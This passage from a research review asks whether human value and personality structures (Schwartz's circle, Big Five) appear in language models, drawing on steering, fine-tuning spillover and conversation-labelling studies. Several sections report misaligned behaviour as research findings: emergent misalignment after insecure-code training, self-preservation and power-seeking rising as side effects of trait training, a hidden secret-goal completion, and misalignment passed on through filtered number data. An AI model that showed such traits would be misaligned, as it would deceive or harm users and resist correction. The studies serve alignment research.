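The vectors so far come from arguments that other people wrote. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) derived theirs from models' own replies in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and had post-trained models answer each one under two conditions. The system prompt was empty in the unprompted condition and contained an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values in the prompted condition.

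GPT-4o mini then judged whether each reply expressed the value in question. Each combination of value and condition had one vector, which was the average activity for replies that expressed the value minus the average for replies that didn't.

Han and colleagues compare the two vectors for a value by splitting them into a shared direction and a difference direction. For example, if two arrows of equal length on a map have compass bearings of 10 and 70 degrees, their shared direction is 40 degrees, halfway between them. The difference direction is at right angles to the shared direction.

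In Qwen2.5-7B, the ten shared directions grouped into Schwartz's four broad domains, such as openness and conservation. A two-dimensional map captured 72.5 per cent of the variation among them, while the best such map of ten random directions would capture only about a quarter. The difference directions did not form a circle.

The fit to the four domains was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Four random points would fit the corners of a square at 0.5 on average when the map can be rotated, flipped and resized, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The fit for all ten values is more informative, and Han and colleagues found that it was better than chance.

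When Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted counterpart, the differences for all ten values pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along the average of these differences also made models better at following an instruction to mark gender in a translation, a task unrelated to Schwartz's values. A value prompt therefore seems to activate the value and also strengthen a general tendency to follow instructions. This second effect is nearly the same for every value, so it can't produce the circular arrangement of Schwartz's values.

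The main weakness of the persona studies was that a prompt supplied the character. If the assistant's ordinary replies use some of the same internal directions as its prompted ones, the circle of values found in role-play is not confined to role-play.

Steering experiments support a partial overlap. The table gives the average change in the steered value's score on Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale, across five languages.

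| Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.21 |
| Unprompted, with the prompted part removed | +0.47 |
| Prompted, with the unprompted part removed | +1.62 |

Removing what the two vectors have in common eliminates most of the unprompted vector's effect but leaves most of the prompted vector's, perhaps because the prompted vector also pushes the model to follow instructions in general.

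The unprompted vectors may partly represent the topic of the conversation. Replies that express achievement probably answer different messages from replies that don't, such as requests for career advice rather than recipes, and a vector that separates the two groups could reflect that difference too.

### Causal graphs of values

A circle shows which values go together, but not which ones affect which. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn how values affect one another in two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about 17 dimensions, including achievement, empathy, resilience and religiousness. To make the answers vary, they combined 100 personas (and an empty one) with 25 internal changes. Each change took one of the sparse features most active on the phrase "your values"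 and multiplied it by 100.

A standard algorithm turned the resulting 2,525 sets of scores into a graph. It first links every pair of dimensions, then removes a link if the two dimensions are no longer correlated when other dimensions are held constant. For example, if empathy and religiousness correlate only because both rise with understanding, they won't correlate among answers with the same level of understanding, so the algorithm removes the link between them. It then uses the pattern of the remaining links to give some of them a direction.

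Kang and colleagues tested the graphs on 25 new personas and new questions. When a dimension changed, they counted how often the dimensions downstream of it changed too. They compared the results with a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

| Model and method | Predicted changes, learned graph | Predicted changes, reference graph | Unpredicted changes, learned graph | Unpredicted changes, reference graph |
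|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, personas | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, sparse features | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama, personas | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama, sparse features | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The learned graphs predicted side effects better than the reference graph in every case. In Gemma, however, changing a sparse feature moved the dimensions the learned graph predicted only slightly more often than the others (0.57 against 0.51). The changes the reference graph predicted were always rarer than those it didn't predict.

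Kang and colleagues conclude that models' values are structured differently from people's. Their comparison can't support that, because GPT-4o drew the reference graph. It was prompted to give as many causal links as possible, based on common sense and principles such as Schwartz's theory. Most of the 17 dimensions are not among Schwartz's values, and one of them is anxiety disorder. His theory also includes no directed links between values. The reference graph's failure therefore shows only that GPT-4o guessed badly. The test also counts any change as a success, even if a value rises when it should fall under the theory.

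Kang and colleagues asked Gemma and Llama to draw their own graphs of how values influence each other. These also predicted the models' changes less well than the learned graphs did. The relations a model describes between values may therefore differ from those that govern its answers, although models this small may just be bad at drawing graphs.

### Knowing values and having them

A model may represent power and universalism as opposites only because people's writing treats them that way. We should therefore expect to find the circle inside a model even if the circle doesn't influence the model's own choices.

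The same gap exists in research on people. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) describes the British and Brazilian experiments in which judgements of meaning alone produced a rough circle. In one of them, 152 participants arranged Schwartz's values on a screen, placing similar ones close together, and rated how important each value was to them. The map of meanings and the map of priorities matched at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, so we can't tell from a circle alone whether it comes from people's priorities or from their understanding of the words.

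A person may still see two values, such as wealth and ambition, as close in meaning while wanting only one of them. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's judgements of the similarity between two values correlated at only −0.26 with the gap in importance between them.

The wording of a questionnaire can be enough to produce results as consistent as human answers. Pellert and colleagues, who recovered a rough circle from the wording of Schwartz's questionnaire, also used the wording to calculate how well the three items for each value agree. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement, averaged 0.77 for their best model, compared with 0.70 for human answers and about zero for random numbers. The questionnaire is available online, so the model may have seen it in training, but that would be another way to reproduce the circle without having the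 values.

Like Abootorabi and colleagues, they first subtracted an overall average. Without that step, the embeddings produced hardly any negative correlations, so conflict between values was barely visible.

### How much personality is in the adjectives

The Big Five have a similar problem, since psychologists partly derived them from trait words. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) measured how much of the structure a language model can recover from words alone. It used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, which has no assistant character.

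They gave it the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and condescending personality", and repeated this with 435 different adjectives in place of "condescending". For each adjective, they recorded the 1,024 numbers the model used to represent the blanks. Two adjectives count as similar if the model predicts similar words in the blanks for both. They could then run factor analysis on the 1,024 numbers as if they were ratings from 1,024 people.

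Cutler and Condon compared the result with 583 people's ratings of themselves or others they knew. The first three factors matched the human ones with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. By the standard they adopted, only the first is a fair match, but all three are far from random. In the human ratings, a three-factor solution corresponds closely to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. The language model recovered neuroticism and openness only weakly and inconsistently.

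If a chatbot's activity contained directions for agreeableness and extraversion, the vocabulary of personality could explain them. A separate direction for neuroticism that also affected the chatbot's choices would be harder to explain by vocabulary, at least with a model like DeBERTa as the baseline.

### Recognising a value in a story

Recent assistants are good at identifying values in what people write, although they also tend to confuse values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models had to name the value each text expressed, regardless of their own preferences. In the 20 models with reliable output, the first choice was right 68.3 per cent of the time, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2 per cent of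 the time. People also found the task hard, and two annotators chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts.

When the models were wrong, they chose a neighbouring value in 50.9 per cent of cases. The figure would have been 24.4 per cent if they had kept their general preferences for certain labels but otherwise erred at random. They chose an opposite value in 6.4 per cent of cases, compared with an expected 10.8 per cent.

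These errors could also explain some of the steering results. If a model often mistakes a text about universalism for one about benevolence, its internal directions for the two values are probably similar, so steering it towards one will also make it favour answers that express the other. This side effect would match the circle because the model confuses the two values, whether or not caring about all people leads it to care about those close to it.

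The confusion also runs mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, mistaking a demand for equal treatment for kindness, but made the reverse mistake in only 2.9 per cent of cases. Neither distance on a circle nor the similarity between two steering vectors can capture this asymmetry, because both are the same in either direction.

A model can read values well and still draw on a narrower range of them than people do. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models for the morals of 14 stories in 14 languages. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were close in meaning to people's, and human raters preferred them. But the models' morals varied less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values, even though the prompts asked the models to answer as native speakers from each country.

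### Which results meet the objection?

To meet the objection, a result must show that a value direction changes what a model does in a task where recognising the value is not enough. The similarities between steering vectors don't show this, because the values also form a circle in a text embedding, which has no behaviour.

The side effects in *Steering Geometry* come closer to showing that the structure acts inside the model, because they involve choices and the best of them follow the order well beyond neighbouring values. But the test questions came from the same kind of arguments as the vectors, so adding a security vector to the model's activity may favour any answer that sounds like security. The unprompted vectors in *Dual Mechanisms* come from a better source, the assistant's own replies. The shared circle shows that the assistant's knowledge of values is active when it speaks for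 itself, though the values expressed in its replies may still depend mostly on what users ask.

Han and colleagues report the strongest result only briefly. They applied their vectors to Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which a player can seek power or break ethical rules. Steering towards power increased both power-seeking and violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. The vectors came from ordinary conversations, so this is evidence that they influence behaviour even in a very different setting. The two values had opposite effects, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

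However, results for two values aren't enough to show that the model's values form a circle. The same result would appear if the model had a single direction from selfish to kind, or if it took on the role of a ruthless player when researchers pushed it towards power. To separate these explanations, researchers would need games with choices that express achievement, tradition and novelty. They could then see whether pushing the model towards power has less effect on values farther from power on the circle.

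Adding a direction also shows only what happens when it is stronger than usual. To find out whether the power direction normally affects a model's play, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the model seeks power less than it did before.

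## Does training one trait into a model move the traits that accompany it in people?

Training a model to show one trait also changes its other traits, partly in line with how traits correlate in people. But the results of the same training on another model predict these changes much better than human trait correlations do. Many of the changes occur no matter which trait the training targets.

Training is the strongest test of a taxonomy because it changes one model instead of comparing many. For example, if a single tendency towards kindness produces both behaviours, training a model to be kind to animals should also make it gentler with users. Researchers use the term "spillover" for a change in a trait that the training did not target.

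### From insecure code to malice

The best-known case of spillover is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1, a newer model, did so about 50 per cent of the time after the same training.

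Three control experiments help to explain the effect:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The answers were identical, so Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the intent the answers imply.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly went on refusing such requests.

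The third control is the most relevant to taxonomies, because willingness to help other people do harm and malice towards the user did not change together. If models varied only on a single scale from good to bad, both kinds of training should have had similar effects.

### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. If post-training selects and refines one of the characters a base model can imitate, each training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. Training on an answer therefore makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

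This invented case has three possible characters. Each figure in the last column is the character's starting probability multiplied by the chance that the character writes the insecure code, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100 per cent.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 19% |
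| Careless | 7% | 30% | 44% |
| Malicious | 3% | 60% | 38% |

The malicious character is now far more likely, so the model is also more likely to show that character's other habits. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have written it 80 per cent of the time, and the probability of each character would not have changed, which matches the result of the second control.

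The arithmetic is only a sketch. If it were literally true, thousands of such examples would leave almost nothing but the malicious character, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time. Marks and colleagues also think the strict claim that fine-tuning is simply updating on evidence is somewhat too strong.

Evidence from inside models supports the looser version. Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a "toxic persona" component in GPT-4o's internal activity that strengthens or weakens emergent misalignment. This component is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, as one would expect if the characters come from the original training text.

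Most characters in that text are human, so under the persona selection model we should expect human-like clusters of traits. But the text also contains fictional AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Selection among characters can therefore produce clusters of traits that psychologists haven't found in people.

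In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) report a close match with a human cluster, the three Dark Triad traits. They profiled 318 people on these traits using questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games of risk and deception, then fine-tuned models on questionnaires about the traits. Training on as few as 36 items shifted the models' behaviour to closely resemble that of antisocial people, including on tasks outside the training data. However, a questionnaire about dark traits describes a familiar type of person, so the result is better evidence that a model can adopt a whole character than that training one trait also shifts the others.

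### Twenty-four traits and four ways to raise them

A stricter test raises traits one at a time and measures all the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this with 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism, cooperation, sycophancy and self-preservation. They used four methods:

- A system prompt told the model to show the trait.
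- Eight sample answers in the prompt demonstrated it.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 50 sample answers.
- Reinforcement learning had the model write its own answers and rewarded those that showed more of the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base model it came from, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, which left 240 combinations of trait, method and model. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of these because the target trait had barely moved.

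Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged each answer from 0 to 100 on the trait in question, after discarding answers that gave no evidence about it. The researchers converted each score *s* to log-odds:

logit(*q*) = log(*q* / (1 − *q*)), where *q* = (*s* + 0.5) / 101

This stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50 to 60 adds 0.40, while going from 90 to 100 adds 3.15, so a trait that starts near its maximum can still show a rise. They averaged the results over at least 100 test questions and divided by the trait's standard deviation, which puts all traits in the same units. Spillover from trait A to trait B is then

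S(A → B) = score on B after raising A − score on B before

The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target trait. To keep the overlap from being trivial, the researchers had removed or rewritten questions where answers meant to show one trait also scored highly on several others.

### What predicts the spillover?

The table shows how well various forecasts ranked the spillover from fine-tuning.

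| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given no theory | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral material | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
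| Effect of B on A, used to predict A on B | 0.18 |

Human correlations carry some information, since they score 0.32 and useless ones would score about zero. Hunter and colleagues describe 0.32 as roughly half of the predictable signal, because the three models' spillover patterns correlate with one another at only 0.69. The share of variance is much smaller. If we treat 0.69 as a reliability, the best possible single forecast for all the models would score about √0.69, or 0.83. Human correlations then account for (0.32/0.83)², or about 15 per cent, of the variance in the pattern the models share.

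The human forecast was also partly guesswork. No single study has measured all 24 traits in people, and one of them, claiming superintelligence, has no obvious human counterpart. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of expected human links drawn from the literature, which covered only 27 of the 276 pairs of traits. Claude then placed every trait on six broad human dimensions and calculated the remaining correlations from those positions. On the pairs with the strongest human evidence, the forecast reached 0.41, so better human data might improve the overall result somewhat.

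Claude did about as well without being told to use human psychology. Human psychology may still be relevant, because Claude's intuitions about which traits go together presumably come largely from human writing.

### Drift towards the base model

Drift is the part of the change that occurs whichever trait the training targets. After trait training, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often (+0.72), comply with more harmful requests (+0.56) and show less care for the user (−0.99). Fine-tuning it on material designed to teach no trait in particular moved all three in the same directions, but by smaller amounts.

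These changes look like a partial loss of post-training. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between it and its base model, and at 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Further training, whatever its content, apparently removes some of the assistant's character.

Because of drift, the comparison between 0.58 and 0.32 is weaker evidence against the human taxonomies than it appears. For example, if every kind of training lowered care for the user by about 1.0, training for narcissism might lower it by 1.2 and training for honesty by 0.8. Human psychology predicts that narcissism should reduce care and honesty should increase it, so the prediction about honesty would appear wrong. With the drift subtracted, however, the two effects would be −0.2 and +0.2, as predicted. A fairer test would therefore remove drift before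 comparing the remaining effects with human correlations.

### Three recurring factors

Hunter and colleagues did remove each method's average change before looking for clusters. They treated the altered versions of each model as a population of 73 to 89 respondents and ran factor analysis on 19 traits. Three factors accounted for about half the variance. The table uses shorter factor labels than the researchers' and lists each trait under the factor it loads on most strongly.

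| Factor | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| Kindness | Agreeableness 0.88, care for the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, care for animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Integrity | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

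The kindness factor looks much like agreeableness in the Big Five. The integrity factor resembles honesty-humility, which the HEXACO model adds to five other dimensions. The grandiosity factor combines narcissism, risk-taking and ambition, which also occur together in people.

The boundaries between the models' factors are less humanlike. In people, honesty-humility correlates at about −0.40 with narcissism and −0.45 with spitefulness, so we might expect both traits at the low end of the integrity factor. In the models, narcissism falls mainly under grandiosity and spitefulness under low kindness. However, the method forces the factors to be uncorrelated, which could hide some of the opposition between honesty and narcissism.

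The factors are very similar in all three models, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the best 5 per cent of shuffled data. But two of the models are the same system before and after post-training, and some of the agreement may arise because all three learned from the same sample answers and had the same judge. The number of factors is also uncertain. The usual test supported three for the Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but just one or two when it was limited to the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait.

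The Big Five could not have reappeared in full, because only agreeableness and neuroticism were among the 24 traits. Fine-tuning did not raise neuroticism in any model, and it raised agreeableness only in the base model, perhaps because the assistants were already very agreeable. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an assistant becomes more agreeable or more neurotic, and none about extraversion.

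In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers looked for the same structure inside a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on each of 24 traits and recorded how its internal activity on neutral prompts shifted. The shifts all pointed in broadly similar directions, mainly because of a change common to all the fine-tuned models. After the researchers removed that common change, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed internally than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in that version, only empathy stood out in the internal activity.

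### Cooperation, spite and self-preservation

Training for cooperation went most clearly against the human pattern. It made models less agreeable (−0.52), less caring towards the user (−0.52), more punitive (+0.62) and more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84), all the opposite of what human psychology predicts.

One possible reason is that the model learned to go along with whatever it was asked, which counts as cooperative in most of the training examples and as harmful compliance elsewhere. Drift may also contribute, since drift alone raises compliance by 0.56 and lowers care for the user by 0.99 in Qwen3.5-9B. The comparison is rough because those figures are for one model and the cooperation figures are averages over three, but cooperation training may have affected care for the user less than most other training did.

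Training for spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spite by only 0.12. A correlation between two traits in people is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

The persona selection model can explain why training one trait might move a second trait more than training the second would move the first. Suppose that out of 100 characters in the training text, 40 seek power, 10 are spiteful and 8 are both. Learning that a character is spiteful raises the chance that it seeks power from 40 to 80 per cent, while learning that it seeks power raises the chance that it is spiteful only from 10 to 20 per cent. On the log-odds scale, the changes are 1.79 and 0.81, even though the correlation between the two traits is 0.27 in both directions.

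Self-preservation belongs to none of the three factors, and its highest loading is only −0.07. The human forecast for it was worse than no forecast (−0.14). Yet it was the worrying trait that harmless training raised most often. Training a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10, and training it in rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57. It makes sense for a fictional AI that claims sentience to resist shutdown too, but psychologists have no comparable correlation in people, because hardly anyone denies being conscious. The persona selection model and the human taxonomies predict different results here, and the evidence favours selection among characters that include machines.

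The persona selection model explains the effect of training method less well. If raising a trait selects a character, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should select roughly the same one, but the spillover from the two methods correlated at only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the model points in the right direction but leaves much unexplained.

### What else was in the training data?

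Some of the difference between methods may come from the sample answers used for fine-tuning, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. An answer written to show risk-taking also has a particular tone, length and level of politeness, and fine-tuning teaches the model these along with the trait. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it picks up less of another writer's style.

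In a side experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models, none of which had been told to show any trait. With two of the three, Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. Across the traits, the shift correlated with the gap between Llama and the other model at 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation for Nemotron was 0.38, no better than chance.

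Filtering the text may not solve the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every answer containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. If number sequences can carry traits, 50 answers in fluent prose probably teach more than one trait.

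Two other limits of the spillover study seem less serious. Each training run used a single random seed, but chance alone would not make different models agree at 0.71. One judge produced all the scores, but they correlated at 0.92 with Claude Haiku 5.5's scores on a subset of 1,200 answers. The two judges could still share errors, since the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human judgement.

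### Training in single values

The traits above come mostly from personality research and AI safety. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) instead trained eight models on values, choosing fifteen that can show in a chatbot's replies, such as honesty, creativity, humour and privacy. For each value, they took pairs of answers from existing datasets in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the models to prefer that answer. They then instructed the models to express the value in responses to prompts about 212 political issues, and used a language model to list the values in those responses.

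Models trained for justice also expressed fairness and equality, and models trained for creativity also expressed innovation. These values are so close in meaning that finding them together hardly tests a taxonomy. Other values seem to appear regardless of which value a model was trained for. When base models were trained for each of the 14 values other than empathy, empathy was still among the five most frequent values in 12 cases, including training for violence and for deception.

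The effect on refusals is more informative because harmful requests were not part of the target values. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, and training for creativity made them refuse fewer. That would fit Schwartz's circle, where creativity belongs to self-direction, opposite the rule-following of conformity and security. But creative models may instead be treating a harmful request as a writing exercise. Training for creativity also lowered refusals more than training for violence or deception did, which is less surprising given that creativity had 30,779 training pairs and violence had 637.

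Training on any of the fifteen values made models more validating and more inclined to express empathy with the user. As with drift, a change that occurs whichever value is trained is not evidence that two particular values belong together.

### From value ratings to verdicts

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested whether changing a model's self-reported ratings of Schwartz's ten values also changes its behaviour. They wrote 594 short descriptions of the values and trained three models to give every description of one value the lowest rating, 1 out of 6. The training data kept the original ratings for the other nine values, so the experiment can't show whether neighbouring values would otherwise have moved.

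Ratings of new descriptions of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Nie and colleagues then used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. If the probability of blaming the writer rises by 10 points and the probability of excusing the writer falls by 10, the score in the table is 20.

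| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

Five of the seven values carried over in every model, so training on self-report can affect judgements about situations the training never mentioned. This effect is stronger than the weak link between ordinary questionnaire scores and behaviour would suggest, though judging a stranger is still closer to giving an opinion than to acting.

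Results were mixed in the text adventures of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which require choices. Lowering achievement reduced game scores in all three models. Lowering power left power-seeking unchanged in Qwen, raised it in Llama and reduced it slightly in Falcon. Yet steering a Qwen model's internal activity towards power had increased power-seeking in the same games. Nie and colleagues point out that their descriptions of power were about legitimate influence and recognition, whereas the games measure a ruthless kind.

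Wording also explains much of the failure on conformity. Three quarters of the conformity descriptions used words of restraint, such as "follow" and "obey", compared with under a fifth in most of Schwartz's other groups of values. When GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions as things a person actively does, all three models' scores became positive (2.0 to 3.6). Rewriting the universalism descriptions with words of restraint had the opposite effect, lowering Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8.

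The rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning, but some lost part of it. In one example, setting one's own goals became having clear goals, which is no longer about independence. A change of meaning could weaken an effect, but it doesn't easily explain a reversal. If a single tendency towards universalism influenced both the ratings and the verdicts, lowering it should not have moved Qwen's verdicts in opposite directions depending on the wording of the descriptions.

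## Which dimensions appear when researchers start from model behaviour?

When researchers start from what models write and do, the dimensions they find depend on the behaviour they observe. In ordinary conversations, assistants vary in whether they accommodate the user or warn about risks. Agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, differ in how often they state a plan and how they word their reports. Some of these dimensions resemble human values, but part of the resemblance may come from the researchers' prompts or AI labellers.

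### What researchers have to choose

In the training experiments, researchers picked the traits and values in advance. Researchers who start from behaviour avoid that choice, but they still have to decide what to record. If a user asks an assistant whether to quit a secure job, for example, a researcher could record which values the reply expresses, count the words that express emotion or certainty, or note only whether the model said to quit.

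Somebody then has to label the material. With hundreds of thousands of texts, that is usually another language model.

Researchers also have to compress the labels into a few dimensions. They can group labels by meaning, which puts "child safety" next to "patient wellbeing" even if the two never occur in the same conversation. Factor analysis instead groups labels by correlation, so labels that tend to occur together end up in the same dimension. Only correlations can show that two values support each other or conflict in a model.

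### Asking models for value words

An early attempt asked models to name their values. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) based their method, ValueLex, on the lexical hypothesis behind the Big Five. They ran more than 30 models under many settings, such as different temperatures, and counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent. The 525 respondents produced 43,884 words, and the researchers reduced these to 197 distinct value terms. They grouped the terms that occurred together, refined the groups by meaning, and had GPT-4 name them. This gave three dimensions: competence (accuracy, helpfulness), character (empathy, altruism) and integrity (fairness, transparency).

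Base models gave more varied answers. Their 564 distinct words fell into four groups similar to Schwartz's four broad groups. One base model listed family, happiness, work and money, while the post-trained model Tulu 2 listed confidentiality, competence and integrity.

This difference is consistent with base models learning the human value structure and post-training displacing it. But base models often replied with stray text, and one completed the sentence "I…" with a question about upgrading computer memory. GPT-4 was also surely trained on text about Schwartz, so it may have recognised his groups when it named the clusters.

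*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* found further problems with ValueLex. It matched ValueLex's words to Schwartz's ten values and found none for achievement, self-direction or hedonism, although models' advice expressed all three. It also calculated how often the values occurred together, and the results mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. The list format may explain this mismatch. Someone listing five values has little reason to include both "honesty" and "truthfulness", so closely related values can look unrelated.

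### Five factors from models' advice

Those researchers then built their own system from replies to requests for advice. They gave 33 post-trained models 21 different prompts each, which made 693 respondents. They scored the replies on 123 values with generative psychometrics, the method behind the earlier study of 17 models. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, produced five factors:

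- Social responsibility includes equity, empathy and teamwork.
- Risk-taking includes boldness and adventure, with stability at the opposite end.
- Rule-following includes order, prudence and punctuality.
- Self-competence includes confidence, impact and achievement.
- Rationality includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence.

The factors form a circle. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. The researchers also scored the same respondents on Schwartz's ten values, which are listed here in the order they appear on his circle.

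| Schwartz's value | Correlation with risk-taking | Correlation with social responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | 0.19 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | −0.12 |
| Security | −0.78 | 0.32 |
| Power | 0.16 | −0.35 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Self-direction | 0.60 | 0.05 |

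The correlations in the risk-taking column rise and fall around the circle of values much as Schwartz's theory predicts. The risk-taking factor is close to his axis from openness to conservation. Social responsibility is a rougher match for self-transcendence. Rationality has no clear counterpart, since its highest correlation with any of the ten values is 0.47.

Nineteen of the 21 prompts were adapted value anchors, one for each of Schwartz's nineteen values, so the result does not show that models produce his axis by themselves. Researchers who tell models to be adventurous in some runs and obedient in others will find a dimension from adventure to obedience. The scoring model may also have supplied some of the structure, as it may have in the earlier study.

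The five factors predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did. A simple classifier used a pair of models' value scores to predict which one scored higher on a safety benchmark. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the five factors, 81 per cent with Schwartz's four broad groups and 74 per cent with his ten values. These figures varied by 9 to 16 points, so the six-point lead over the four groups is small. The ten values did worse than the four groups that contain them, which suggests that the classifier had too many predictors for so few models. If so, the number of dimensions may matter more than which ones they are.

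On held-out data, the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the four groups and 0.23 for the ten values. It had an advantage because the researchers built it from the other half of the same data and dropped values that didn't load clearly. Even so, it fell well short of the usual 0.95 cutoff for good fit.

### Values in Claude's conversations

Real conversations avoid the problem of prompts that supply the values. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a judgement rather than state facts. Claude then read each conversation and named the values in the assistant's replies. A value was any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply. For example, if a user complained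 about their role at work and the assistant suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

This produced 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9 per cent. The researchers grouped the values by meaning into five families: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. More than half of the labels were practical or epistemic, and human value theories barely cover either. Huang and colleagues also found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, but equivalents are easy to find among 3,307 terms. Because the families are based on meaning, they also can't show which values conflict.

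Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, adds the correlations. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. According to The Decoder, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. They were split evenly between three Claude models and 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers compressed the labels into four axes:

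| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Harm reduction, responsible guidance |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency |
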